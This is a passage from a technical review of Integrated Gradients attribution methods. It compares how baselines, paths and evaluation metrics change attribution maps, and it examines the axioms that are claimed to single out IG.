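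Most studies of IG variants report benchmark scores instead of measuring how much the attributions change. Two methods with different scores on the same test must produce different maps, but methods with equal scores may also produce different maps. Suppose a bird covers 100 pixels of a photograph. One map gives the same positive score to 50 pixels on the head, the other to 50 pixels on the wing, and both give zero to everything else. Both maps have a localisation AUC of 0.75, but they share no highlighted pixels.

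In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels and colleagues computed maps for 1,000 photographs with several baselines, found the centre of mass of each map, and removed a box around it. All the baselines scored about the same, and only slightly better than random maps. This may be because the object is usually near the middle of a photograph, so very different maps can have nearly the same centre. When the researchers removed the highest-scoring pixels individually, uniform noise and training images scored better than most other baselines.

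### Does Guided IG do well with any baseline?

Kapishnikov and colleagues varied both the baseline and the path in one experiment and measured the localisation AUC. They ran each method from a black image, averaged its runs from a black and a white image, and averaged its runs from two random images. Blur IG has no separate baseline setting, so its scores are the same in all three cases.

| Images | Baseline | IG | Blur IG | Guided IG, no anchors | Guided IG, 20 anchors |
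|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Inception | black | 0.655 | 0.662 | 0.712 | 0.696 |
| | black and white | 0.667 | 0.662 | 0.738 | 0.714 |
| | two random | 0.689 | 0.662 | 0.722 | 0.704 |
| Open Images | black | 0.557 | 0.619 | 0.630 | 0.624 |
| | black and white | 0.572 | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 |
| | two random | 0.600 | 0.619 | 0.607 | 0.617 |
| Retina | black | 0.833 | 0.830 | 0.619 | 0.863 |
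| | black and white | 0.824 | 0.830 | 0.544 | 0.850 |
| | two random | 0.791 | 0.830 | 0.510 | 0.792 |

The Guided IG paper concludes that the method performs well "irrespective of the choice of baseline". With 20 anchors, it beats IG in all nine rows, but its lead depends heavily on the baseline. With a black image as the baseline, the lead is 0.041 on ImageNet, 0.067 on Open Images and 0.030 on the retina images. With two random images, it shrinks to 0.015, 0.017 and 0.001 respectively.

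On the retina images, Guided IG is more sensitive to the baseline than IG. Switching from black to random baselines lowers its score by 0.071 with 20 anchors and by 0.109 without them, compared with 0.042 for IG. Without anchors, its score with random baselines is 0.510, barely above chance. On the ImageNet photographs, by contrast, Guided IG varies less with the baseline than IG and still scores higher than both other methods.

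The best baseline also depends on the images. For IG, random baselines work best on photographs and worst on retina images, possibly because retina images usually have a black border. A black baseline gives that border a score of zero, while a random baseline lets it receive attributions even though it lies outside the lesions. The settings also differ in the number of runs. The black setting uses one run and the others average two, which may reduce noise regardless of the baseline.

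Changing the baseline can even reverse the ranking of the methods. Kapishnikov and colleagues also summed the attributions over image segments with XRAI and measured how well the results located objects in Open Images. With a black baseline, Guided IG without anchors scored 0.718 and IG scored 0.631. With two random baselines, IG scored 0.747 and Guided IG scored 0.674.

### The shift from a baseline against the shift from a path

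In the table above, neither the baseline nor the path consistently matters more. On ImageNet, replacing the black baseline with two random ones raises IG's score by 0.034, while switching to Guided IG with the black baseline raises it by 0.041 or 0.057, depending on the anchors. On the retina images, the path can matter far more than the baseline, since removing the anchors lowers Guided IG's score by over 0.2.

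In other experiments, changing the baseline has a larger effect than changing the path. With ResNet18 on ImageNet, a blurred baseline nearly doubled IG's insertion-minus-deletion score, to 0.304. In the main comparison of *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, which keeps the black baseline for these methods, the guided path reached 0.251, and the paths of Enhanced IG and Manifold IG reached 0.150 and 0.160. Only Spectral IG, at 0.342, gained more from its path than IG gained from the blurred baseline. In Enguehard's tests with DistilBERT on SST2, changing the baseline from the padding token to the mask token improved IG's log-odds nearly four times as much as keeping the padding token and switching to DIG.

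This pattern makes sense for large changes of baseline. A new baseline changes the factor $x_i - x'_i$ for every feature and all the points on the path, while a new path can change attributions only through interactions between features.

For text, the baseline also changes the sum of the attributions. Sinha Roy and Kundu measured a model's output on sequences made only of mask tokens or only of padding tokens. The outputs were 1.36 for a single mask token and 1.40 for a single padding token, but 0.07 and 1.12 for sequences of 100. If the model's output for a 100-token review is 2, the attributions add up to 1.93 with the mask token but 0.88 with the padding token. For a one-word review with the same output, they would add up to only 0.64 with the mask token. A word's score is therefore hard to compare between short and long texts, even with the same baseline token.

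The baseline can also change where the attribution falls in an image. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) ran IG from six baselines per photograph and ranked them by a fitness measure that doesn't use the object's outline. On all seven networks, with small exceptions on two, lower-ranked baselines put a smaller share of the positive attribution inside the object. The six maps of a photograph therefore differed systematically, although an object's outline doesn't show which of its pixels the network used.

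### Tabular data and twelve image baselines

Baselines that do well on photographs can fail on tabular data. In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) tested IG and three related methods on five datasets covering sensor readings, card fraud, crime in US communities, spam, and reoffending. The datasets have 11 to 561 features and about 2,000 to 50,000 rows. For IG, they trained a network with one hidden layer, keeping it simple so that changes to the inputs would show in its predictions.

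Researchers compared six baselines: a constant, the mean of a training sample, a blurred copy, noise centred on the input, uniform noise, and the point farthest from the input. Blurring relies on features having neighbours, so they shuffled the columns 1,000 times and averaged the results. They then replaced the highest-scoring features with random noise and tracked the fall in the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

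All four attribution methods were very sensitive to the baseline. The constant, mean, blurred and centred noise baselines generally did well, while the uniform noise and maximum distance baselines often ranked the features no better than chance. No baseline was best everywhere, and on the fraud data all of them did equally well.

Sturmfels and colleagues, by contrast, found uniform noise to be among the best baselines for photographs. Haug and colleagues suggest that uniform values match tabular data poorly and may lie outside the range of realistic cases. They also suggest that attributions improve as the baseline gets closer to the data, but the way they prepared their data helps the simple baselines. They rescaled each continuous feature to a mean of zero, so a constant of zero is already the average for those features. Their results therefore don't support a zero baseline for raw data,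 where zero can be an unrealistic value, such as a fatal blood sugar level.

The results also vary between networks trained on the same kind of images. Myana and colleagues tried twelve baselines on EVA-02, an image transformer, and on ResNet101. Uniform noise had the best insertion score on EVA-02 (0.618, against 0.591 for the zero baseline) but did worse than the zero baseline on ResNet101 (0.455 against 0.489). A baseline that shuffles the image in windows had the worst insertion and deletion scores on EVA-02 but the best accuracy score. The researchers conclude that the effects depend on the network and follow no systematic pattern.

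The five constant baselines had nearly the same insertion scores, within 0.004 of each other on EVA-02 and 0.010 on ResNet101. This is weak evidence that the baseline's colour doesn't matter for standard IG, because the scores come from entropy-regularized IG, which can give credit to a black pixel even with a black baseline.

### Three methods on ten networks

Singhi and Kumari (2024) is the broadest comparison of IG, Guided IG and Blur IG on the same networks. It covers ten ImageNet classifiers, six of which are in the table. IG and Guided IG both started from black, so any difference between them comes from the path. The accuracy score measures how soon a network classifies a degraded image correctly as the highest-scoring pixels return. Higher values are better throughout the table.

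| Network | Insertion: IG | Guided IG | Blur IG | Accuracy: IG | Guided IG | Blur IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 0.127 | 0.155 | 0.080 | 0.134 | 0.080 | 0.200 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.135 | 0.160 | 0.102 | 0.195 | 0.128 | 0.277 |
| VGG16 | 0.049 | 0.056 | 0.039 | 0.041 | 0.029 | 0.077 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.038 | 0.037 | 0.202 | 0.056 | 0.043 | 0.570 |
| ResNet101V2 | 0.184 | 0.213 | 0.430 | 0.174 | 0.154 | 0.693 |
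| ResNet152V2 | 0.197 | 0.223 | 0.140 | 0.352 | 0.151 | 0.298 |

On the insertion test, Guided IG came first on six of the ten networks and Blur IG on four. On the accuracy test, Guided IG came last on all ten, while Blur IG came first on nine and IG on one. On five networks, the methods ranked in opposite orders on the two tests. Both tests used the same explanations and photographs, so the disagreement comes from the tests themselves. This doesn't establish whether either test measures faithfulness.

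The results also depend on the network. As with VGG16 and VGG19, Blur IG's insertion score differs widely between the closely related ResNet101V2 and ResNet152V2, while IG's score hardly changes.

These results also conflict with those of Kapishnikov and colleagues on a closely related test, which tracks the class probability instead of the accuracy. Guided IG beat IG on all three ImageNet networks in their experiments, but on none of the ten in the 2024 study. Kapishnikov and colleagues averaged black and white baselines for this test, while Singhi and Kumari used only black, so part of the conflict may come from the baseline. The networks and test details also differed.

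Guided IG's scores can vary even when the setup looks the same. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* and Kim and colleagues' study of latent paths both report a score of 0.526 for plain IG on pet photographs with VGG16. Guided IG scores 0.471 in the first paper, below plain IG, and 0.556 in the second, above it.

Numerical error may contribute to such differences. Singhi and Kumari noticed that Guided IG's maps looked starkly different when they ran the same computation on a GPU and a CPU. A rounding error can change which pixels Guided IG moves first, which changes every later step. In the opening table, shifting the baseline by 0.01 is enough to give one feature all the credit.

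They then compressed photographs as JPEG files and measured the mean squared difference between the maps before and after. On InceptionV3, the negative logarithm of this difference was 2.62 for IG, 3.47 for Blur IG and 0.85 for Guided IG. If the logarithm is natural, the mean squared difference was about six times as large for Guided IG as for IG, so Guided IG's maps changed about 2.4 times as much in root-mean-square terms. The measure is only a rough comparison because it depends on the overall size of the scores, but it uses the maps themselves.

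### Few studies compare the attributions directly

Few researchers have measured how well the rankings of two IG variants agree. The clearest attempt is *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, the 2026 work on detecting depression from brain recordings. It compares the rankings of 19 electrodes under different baselines using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Tau was consistently high, and the overlap of the top electrodes varied little.

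This agreement is less reassuring than it seems. The paper compares a zero baseline with Gaussian noise according to its methods section, but with subject-specific baselines according to its results section. If the methods section is right, the two baselines have the same average, because the researchers had rescaled every channel to a mean of zero. They also took absolute scores and averaged them over time, recordings and subjects before ranking the electrodes. After this averaging, IG and GradCAM, which work quite differently, had a tau of 0.93, so they ordered only about six of the 171 pairs of the 19 electrodes differently. Before the averaging, the attributions over time were too unstable to interpret.

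*Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) scores features over a whole dataset and compares IG with Baseline Shapley, which averages over the orders in which the features can change. The paper found no significant differences between the two methods and recommends IG because it takes less computation. Averaging may also explain this result for paths, since differences on individual inputs can cancel in scores for a whole dataset. The result therefore doesn't show that the two methods agree on a single prediction.

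Rank correlations can exaggerate the agreement between image maps. *A Note about* (2018), a comment on an earlier test of attribution methods, points out that pixels with a score of zero in both maps push the correlation towards 1. Suppose two maps use different paths from the same black baseline, and 80% of the image's pixels are black and so score zero in both. If we rank the absolute scores, the correlation is about 0.98 even when the two maps order the remaining pixels independently.

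Leaving out the unchanged pixels solves only part of the problem. In the same comment, the correlation between IG's maps for a trained network and a randomized one settled at about 0.42 on the pixels that did change. IG multiplies the gradients by the same factor $x_i - x'_i$ in both maps, which probably explains why they still correlate. A correlation of 0.4 between two variants could therefore mean that they share little beyond the brightness of the photograph.

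For text, the studies mostly compare how far the output falls when the top words are removed. Aghababaei and colleagues found small differences between four baselines on such tests, but that doesn't show whether the baselines gave the same top words. A direct comparison would also have to cover settings other than the baseline. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) treats IG as eight methods by combining two baselines, two numbers of steps, and two outputs to explain (the probability or the raw score).

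### When would a reader conclude something different?

A large change in the ranking can leave the main conclusion intact. In the EEG study, DeepSHAP, which compares each recording with 40 real ones, had a tau of only 0.36 to 0.44 with the other methods, so roughly 50 of the 171 electrode pairs were in a different order. But for patients with depression, both DeepSHAP and IG emphasized electrodes on the right side of the head, including T6, O2 and F4. The two methods therefore agree on which side of the head mattered, though they might disagree on the single most important electrode.

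A small change in the attributions can also reverse a conclusion. Suppose a loan applicant's income, savings and age get scores of 0.80, 0.30 and 0.05, and a different baseline changes the score for age to −0.05. The cosine similarity between the two sets of scores is still 0.99, but the applicant is now told that their age counted against them. Morasso and colleagues note that researchers commonly keep only the absolute values of attributions, which would hide this reversal. They consider the sign essential in medicine, where it could show whether a larger hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, is evidence of health or disease.

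If the features don't interact, some conclusions don't depend on the baseline. In the earlier risk model, blood sugar's attribution is −0.5 for a diabetic patient and −1 for a healthy one when the baseline is 0. With a baseline of 90, the attributions are 0.5 and 0. The diabetic patient's is 0.5 higher in both cases, because changing the baseline shifts both attributions by the same amount. The ranking of two features for the same patient can still change. If blood pressure has an attribution of 0.2 for the diabetic patient, it ranks above blood sugar with a baseline of 0 and below it with a baseline of 90. In a network with interactions, even the difference between the two patients can change, because the effect of blood sugar depends on the values that the other features take along the path.

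## Can evaluation metrics show which variant is better?

Attributions vary so much with the baseline and the path that we want a way to test which ones to trust. Testing a classifier is easy because people can label the photographs and count the network's mistakes, but nobody can label each pixel's true contribution to the output. Sturmfels and colleagues explain in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* that this is because we don't know what the network is doing, and that we wouldn't need the attributions if we did.

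Researchers therefore measure proxies, such as how well a map matches the object or how far the output falls when they remove the highest-scoring pixels. A better score is informative only to the extent that the proxy reflects the pixels' true contributions.

### Localisation rewards maps that look like the object

A map that covers the object is a good explanation only if the network used the object. Sturmfels and colleagues built a case where it didn't by giving the top left corner of handwritten digit images a brightness that encodes the digit, from black for 0 to white for 9. A network trained on these images was over 99% accurate, and removing the patch from the test images showed that the network relied heavily on it. Expected gradients highlighted the patch, while an edge detector with some smoothing highlighted the digit. Scoring the two maps by their overlap with the digit would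 have favored the edge detector.

Kapishnikov and colleagues included an edge detector in their tests on real photographs. It scores each pixel by its average difference in brightness from its eight neighbours, without using the network. On MobileNet, it had a localisation AUC of 0.611, compared with 0.629 for IG. Since chance is 0.5, the edge detector achieved 86% of IG's lead over chance.

On Open Images, the edge detector even beat IG. The table compares this result with the softmax information curve, which measures how quickly the network's probability rises as the highest-scoring regions appear. IG and Guided IG average one run from a black baseline and one from a white baseline.

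| Method, on Open Images | Localisation AUC | Information curve |
|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.606 | 0.537 |
| IG | 0.572 | 0.694 |
| Blur IG | 0.619 | 0.659 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.625 | 0.634 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.639 | 0.701 |
| GradCAM | 0.474 | 0.662 |

Guided IG with 20 anchors ranks first in both columns, but the other methods change order. IG moves from fifth to second. GradCAM does worse than chance at finding the objects but better than Blur IG at finding what raises the output.

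Two localisation measures can also rank the same methods differently. Guided IG had a higher localisation AUC than IG on all three ImageNet networks tested in its original paper. But it scored lower than IG on the overlap measure used by Myana and colleagues on all six of their networks, for example 0.050 against 0.083 on MobileNetV4.

The networks differed, and the metrics also depend on different properties of the map. The AUC depends only on the order of the pixels, while the overlap depends on which scores pass fixed thresholds, the lowest of them 0.05. For example, if a map gives one pixel of a 100-pixel bird a score of 1, the other 99 a score of 0.04, and the background 0, its AUC is 1. But only one pixel passes at each threshold, so its overlap is 0.01.

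### Removing pixels requires another baseline

Deletion and insertion tests measure the network's response, so they don't depend on which parts of the image people expect to matter. But the network needs a value for every pixel, so removed pixels must be filled in, and choosing the fill value raises the same problem as choosing a baseline for IG.

For a linear model, IG achieves the best possible deletion score when its baseline is the value the metric uses to replace removed features. Replacing feature $i$ with the value $r_i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$. The deletion score adds up the outputs after each removal, so features removed earlier affect more of the sum. The best ranking therefore puts the features with the largest $w_i(x_i - r_i)$ first, and this expression is the IG attribution with $r$ as the baseline.

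For example, take $F = x_1 + 2x_2$ at the input (0.9, 0.6), where the output is 2.1.

| Replacement value and IG baseline | IG of $x_1$ | IG of $x_2$ | Output without $x_1$ | Output without $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

If the test replaces features with 0, removing $x_2$ first lowers the output more, and IG from 0 ranks $x_2$ first. If it replaces them with 0.5, both results reverse.

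Sturmfels and colleagues probably saw this effect in a real network. They removed the highest-scoring pixels by replacing them with either the average colour or a blurred copy. The uniform noise, training image and blurred baselines all did well, and the blurred baseline did especially well when the test also blurred the pixels, with the same width of blur. They wondered whether uniform noise would do even better if the test also used uniform noise, but left that for later work.

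They also doubted the test, because the network has never seen photographs with thousands of altered pixels. Its output may fall because the picture is unfamiliar rather than because the picture has lost information. They point out that IG has the same weakness, since its path also runs through pictures unlike the training data. Their article does not name a best baseline.

### Eleven ways to remove a pixel

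*Back to the Baseline* systematically studies the replacement value. It proves that IG, gradient times input and two methods based on masking all have the best possible deletion score for a linear model when removed features become zero. It also proves that plain gradients and SmoothGrad are best when the test adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature instead of replacing it.

The second proof appears to have a sign error. The noise is positive on average, so adding it to a feature with a positive weight raises the output. Starting with the most negative weights therefore gives the lowest deletion score, which is the reverse of the paper's order. The broader conclusion still holds, because the best order now depends only on the weights and not on the input.

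The researchers then scored 14,000 explanations of a ResNet50 using 11 pixel replacements, including black, the average colour, random noise and shuffled pixels. On the deletion test, the ranking of the attribution methods depended heavily on which replacement they used.

Insertion gave a more stable ranking, but the researchers don't consider this an advantage. The test starts from a picture made entirely of replacement values. They measured how unusual each picture was for the network by its distance from the nearest training image, based on the features the network computes. About 80% of the insertion score came from pictures far from the training data, while about 80% of the deletion score came from pictures close to it. Insertion therefore mainly rewards methods that quickly turn an unusual picture into a familiar one, whichever replacement is used. On a vision transformer, a different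 type of network, even the insertion ranking changed somewhat.

None of the usual replacements was neutral. The network confidently assigned a class to several pictures made up entirely of replacement values. Replacements that removed more information tended to produce stranger pictures.

Filling the gaps with realistic content can also give a correct map a poor score. If a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a correct map will mark the snow. But a generative model will replace the removed snow with more snow, so the network's output hardly falls and the map scores poorly.

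The paper's own replacement is an image optimized so that the activations feeding the network's last layer are all close to zero. At the same degree of strangeness, it removes more information than the usual replacements. But it looks different for each network, and the linear example suggests that a test using it would favour attributions that use the same image as their baseline.

Many papers subtract the deletion score from the insertion score, as the Spectral IG and Manifold-Aligned Guided IG papers do in their main comparisons. But in a test of 12 attribution methods with 10 replacements, the methods' ranking by this combined score still depended on the replacement.

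The dependence is harmless if the question already determines the replacement values. A doctor who wants to know why a patient is at higher risk than a healthy person can start IG from healthy values and use the same values in the deletion test. The test can then compare paths from that baseline, though not always. For $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), setting either feature to 0 lowers the output to 0, and restoring only one from the baseline (0, 0) leaves it at 0. Every ranking therefore gets the same deletion and insertion scores, so neither test can distinguish IG, which gives each feature 1/2, from a path that gives one feature all the credit.

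### Masking words

The same circularity occurs in text evaluations. Sanyal and Ren's paths start from the padding token, and their log-odds metric replaces the top-ranked words with padding. IG and DIG share this advantage, so it doesn't explain why one path scores better than the other. But it can distort comparisons between baseline tokens, and the choice of token made more difference than the choice of path.

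If a model only added up a score for each word, the choice of replacement token wouldn't affect the ranking, because a new token would shift every word's effect by the same amount. But real models also respond to how words combine. For example, a model might give "not bad" a positive score of 0.8.

| Replacement token | Score without "not" | Score without "bad" | More important word |
|---|---|---|---|
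| Padding | 0.1 | 0.3 | "not" |
| Mask | 0.4 | 0.2 | "bad" |

Replacing "not" with the mask token could give the higher score because the model has learned to predict hidden words, and "not" is one word it could predict there. An attribution that starts from padding is more likely to agree with the first row, and one that starts from the mask token is more likely to agree with the second.

Replacing tokens with the same value that IG uses as its baseline doesn't guarantee a good score, however. In Liu and colleagues' tests on the smaller Gemma model, IG from a zero baseline scored clearly worse than gradient times input when tokens were replaced with zeros, but barely worse when they were replaced with padding.

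Deleting words, as the comprehensiveness metric does, avoids having to choose a replacement token. But it leaves fragments such as "a film" instead of full sentences, so the output may again fall because the input is unusual.

### Planting the answer

Researchers can also test the variants on a problem whose answer they know. Zhuo and Ge used XAI-BENCH, a collection of synthetic tests, to compare several IG variants on a small network. The features follow a known distribution and a piecewise function determines the labels, so researchers can compute exact Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all orders in which features can be added.

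The table shows four of the five scores. Effect correlation compares each attribution with the approximate change in output that its feature causes. The retraining score is the network's performance after retraining with features removed. Infidelity measures how badly the attributions predict the effect of changing features, so lower is better. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by sampling.

| Method | Effect correlation | Retraining | Correlation with Shapley values | Infidelity |
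|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.033 | 0.332 | −0.060 | 0.034 |
| IG | 0.349 | 0.356 | 0.714 | 0.015 |
| Guided IG | 0.342 | 0.359 | 0.681 | 0.021 |
| Expected gradients | 0.596 | 0.365 | 0.814 | 0.014 |
| IG² | 0.610 | 0.377 | 0.833 | 0.021 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.370 | 0.340 | 0.901 | 0.015 |

The remaining score, monotonicity, measures whether features with higher attributions add more to the output. IG scored 0.440 on it and random attributions scored 0.458, so it hardly distinguishes between the methods.

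Expected gradients beats IG in every column. But the known answers in the fourth column are Shapley values, which are themselves attributions, and KernelSHAP comes first there because it estimates those values. That test would therefore penalize IG on the earlier example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, where IG and Shapley values disagree and choosing between them is a matter of judgement.

The retraining score deals with strange inputs by retraining the network on the altered data. Sturmfels and colleagues describe how this can make correct attributions look wrong. Suppose a network uses only one of two highly correlated features, and the attributions correctly give importance only to that feature. After that feature is removed, the retrained network uses the other one and performs just as well, as if the removed feature had not mattered.

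A planted feature avoids the need for a formula, but it shows only where credit belongs, not how much. In the digit pictures with the coded corner, the patch for 0 is black, so IG from a black baseline gives it no credit even though the network depends on it. Expected gradients compares the patch with its average brightness, about 128 on a scale from 0 to 255 if all digits are equally common. If the output were linear in that brightness, the patches for 4 and 5, at 113 and 142, would get little credit. A method's result on this test therefore depends partly on which digits the tester picks.

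Planted tests can also be so easy that they don't separate the methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) uses pictures that combine two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trains networks to label only one of them. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation, which is unrelated to Guided IG, both highlighted the right object.

On FunnyBirds, a benchmark of computer-generated birds, Myana and colleagues found only small differences between their entropy-regularized IG and other methods. It led by 3.4% and 2.1% on two scores and was within 1.5% of the best method on the correctness score. On photographs, it led in localisation by about 28% on average.

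### Randomising the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposes a test that doesn't require a known answer. It replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, in a single layer or in one layer after another, and compares the maps before and after. If a map hardly changes, it can't be explaining what the network learned.

Methods that multiply gradients by the input can produce maps that look unchanged after a network layer is randomized, because the input image remains visible in the map. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports that gradient-times-input maps for VGG-19 kept the outline of a bird whichever layer was randomized. IG's factor $x_i - x'_i$ has the same effect.

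*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) leaves this factor out and finds that IG and GradientSHAP, a close relative of expected gradients, then change clearly when the weights are randomized. The paper suggests that part of the change may be extra noise, because random weights can make the network's function less smooth. Without the factor, the scores also no longer add up to the change in output.

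A map only has to depend on the network to pass this test. Guided IG scored higher than IG on Kim and colleagues' version, which suggests that its maps depend more on what the network learned but doesn't show that they are more accurate. Plain gradients, for example, depend entirely on the network, yet they assign no credit to a feature whose effect has levelled off.

A method can also fail the test when its maps are accurate. Sturmfels and colleagues scattered noise over pictures of digits and made the brightness of the noise encode the digit. Expected gradients produced matching maps for a network with over 99% accuracy and one with random weights. The accurate network used the scattered noise, so its map looked as random as the other. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* also finds that the outcome of the test depends on the data.

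### Does agreement between metrics count?

Every metric is imperfect, but agreement between several is still evidence if they err for different reasons. Insertion, deletion and the information curve all feed the network altered images, so a bias that affects one is likely to affect the others. Agreement between localisation and retraining is more informative because these two methods have little in common.

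Zhuo and Ge report the widest range of metrics for several variants, with 19 comparisons across five datasets. The table shows how often each variant beat plain IG.

| Variant | Synthetic data (5) | Localisation (6) | Adding or removing features (8) | Total (19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided IG | 2 | 5 | 5 | 12 |
| Expected gradients | 5 | 5 | 7 | 17 |
| IG² | 4 | 6 | 8 | 18 |

Zhuo and Ge designed IG² and chose its settings, which makes its result less convincing. They had no such stake in expected gradients, which beat IG on almost everything. On the real datasets, expected gradients and IG² both used real examples from other classes, as baselines or references, while IG and Guided IG started from a zero baseline. The agreement between the results for expected gradients and IG² is therefore stronger evidence against the zero baseline on these tasks than for averaging or a particular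 path.

The maps of defects in silicon wafers are an exception to that conclusion, where replacing the black baseline with training data raised plain IG's localisation AUC from 0.732 to 0.810 but lowered its information-curve score from 0.829 to 0.777.

For other methods, the metrics disagree. In Myana and colleagues' experiments, SmoothGrad had the second-highest overlap with the object on five of six networks, but the lowest insertion score on all six. Averaging the metrics would hide this conflict, and the result would depend on how many metrics of each kind were included.

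Adding more metrics doesn't help if a useless map can do well on them. Myana and colleagues also measure the noise in a map by how unpredictably neighbouring scores vary. A map with the same score everywhere has no noise, so it would get the best possible result. They say this measure needs to be used alongside tests of faithfulness and localisation.

Metrics are more useful for finding failures. On the retina images, Guided IG without anchors did worse than the edge detector, whichever baseline it used. Its path is probably the cause. A low localisation score can also mean that the network ignores the annotated region, but IG located the lesions well on the same network.

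## Do the axioms single out a correct baseline or path?

Metrics don't establish which variant is best, and Sundararajan and colleagues relied on axioms instead. In 2017 they claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance, and that the straight line is the only path that also satisfies symmetry. Both claims turned out to need further conditions, and neither determines which baseline to use.

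### From sharing costs to explaining networks

The first claim comes from a theorem about cost sharing. Suppose several towns share a water system, town $i$ wants $x_i$ units of water, and the system costs $F(x)$. Friedman (2004), in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, proved that any method of dividing the cost that satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom is a weighted average of monotone path methods. IG uses a single path, and the Shapley–Shubik method averages over all the orders in which the towns can be added. The paths and weights may depend on the demands $x$, but not on $F$.

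The theorem assumes that extra demand never lowers the cost and that no town pays a negative share. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) points out that neural networks don't fit these assumptions. A network's output can fall as a feature increases, so its attributions can be negative.

The claim is false if scores can be negative. The earlier path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) by way of (0, 2) satisfies all four axioms and gives scores of 2 and −1 for the product $x_1x_2$. When both features are non-negative, raising either one never lowers the product, so every monotone path between these points gives scores of at least 0, and no average of such paths can give −1.

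Non-monotone paths can even give all the credit to a feature that has the same value at the baseline and the input. Only $x_1$ differs between the baseline (0, 1) and the input (1, 1), but a path that goes from (0, 1) to (0, 0), then to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1) gives $x_1$ a score of 0 and $x_2$ a score of 1.

Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no feature get a negative score if the output never falls along any monotone path from the baseline to the input. With this axiom, Friedman's result also holds for smooth networks. It extends to networks with ReLU if the paths don't run along the function's kinks. The straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) breaks this condition for $\max(x_1, x_2)$ because it runs along the kink, where the partial derivatives don't exist, so IG is undefined for that baseline and input. Lundstrom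 and colleagues leave open whether every method that satisfies the original four axioms is an average of paths of some kind.

### When symmetry requires a straight line

Symmetry excludes bent paths in the cases it covers. Suppose two features both go from 0 to 1, and part of the path runs below the diagonal. We can choose a symmetric function whose features interact only in a small spot between the path and the diagonal, and in that spot's mirror image. The path and the diagonal enclose only the first spot, so the bend moves credit from one feature to the other and their scores differ.

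But the axiom covers only features that are equal in both the baseline and the input. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, show that a method can use straight lines in those cases and other paths elsewhere. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give an example for features between 0 and 1:

$$\gamma_i(t) = x'_i + (x_i - x'_i)\,t^{(x_i - x'_i)^2}.$$

Features that change by the same amount move together. From (0, 0) to (1, 0.5) the features change by different amounts, so they don't move together, and the scores for $x_1x_2$ are 0.4 and 0.1, compared with 0.25 each for IG. Lerma and Lucas call their own counterexample artificial and see no reason to abandon the straight line without a justification. Their case for the straight line therefore rests on its simplicity and no longer on its uniqueness.

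Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that IG is the only method with a single monotone path that satisfies both symmetry and an axiom called affine scale invariance. Affine scale invariance requires the scores to stay the same when the user changes a feature's unit or zero point, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and converts the baseline and the model to match. We can therefore rescale any problem so that every feature that differs between the baseline and the input goes from 0 to 1. Symmetry then requires the path to be the diagonal, which is still a straight line after converting back to the original units.

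The restriction to a single path matters because averaging over all orders satisfies both axioms too. A single path takes less computation, but that doesn't make its scores more correct. Other characterizations exclude the average over orders by adding a stronger axiom:

- Proportionality: if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the scores are proportional to the feature values. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at (5, 1), IG gives 180 and 36, while averaging over orders gives 170 and 46.
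- Symmetric monotonicity: if one function never responds more strongly to feature $i$ than another does to feature $j$, then $i$'s score per unit of change can't exceed $j$'s. A feature that doesn't change gets zero.
- The monomial rule: the exponents determine how to divide a product of powers. For $x_1^{100}x_2$ with a zero baseline, IG gives $x_1$ a share of 100/101, while averaging over orders gives it half.

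| Conditions | Methods that satisfy them |
|---|---|
| Completeness, linearity, dummy, implementation invariance | all path methods and their averages, possibly others |
| Completeness, linearity, dummy, non-decreasing positivity | averages of monotone paths |
| A single monotone path, symmetry | IG and many others |
| A single monotone path, symmetry, affine scale invariance | IG |
| Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | IG |
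| Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity | IG (ReLU networks also need non-decreasing positivity) |
| Monomial rule, continuity under polynomial approximation | IG, for smooth functions |

The stronger axioms are also easier to reject. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality seems more natural for dividing a return among investors than for explaining a network. They doubt that any one attribution method is best, and treat the extra axioms as a guide to when IG is preferable.

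### Paths that depend on the model or the image

Kapishnikov and colleagues prove that Guided IG satisfies symmetry even though it doesn't follow the straight line. This doesn't contradict the uniqueness theorem, which covers paths that may depend on the baseline and the input but not on the model. The theorem's proof fixes a path and then chooses a function that gives symmetric features unequal scores on it. That argument doesn't apply to Guided IG, because changing the function also changes the path.

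For the same reason, the theorem isn't an argument against Guided IG. It also doesn't apply to the method in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025), which integrates along the shortest paths in a geometry that depends on the model.

Guided IG does not satisfy linearity. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* defends linearity by arguing that an attribution reduces a model to a sum, so it should preserve any sum the model already contains. This matters more for a model that averages the outputs of several networks than for a single network.

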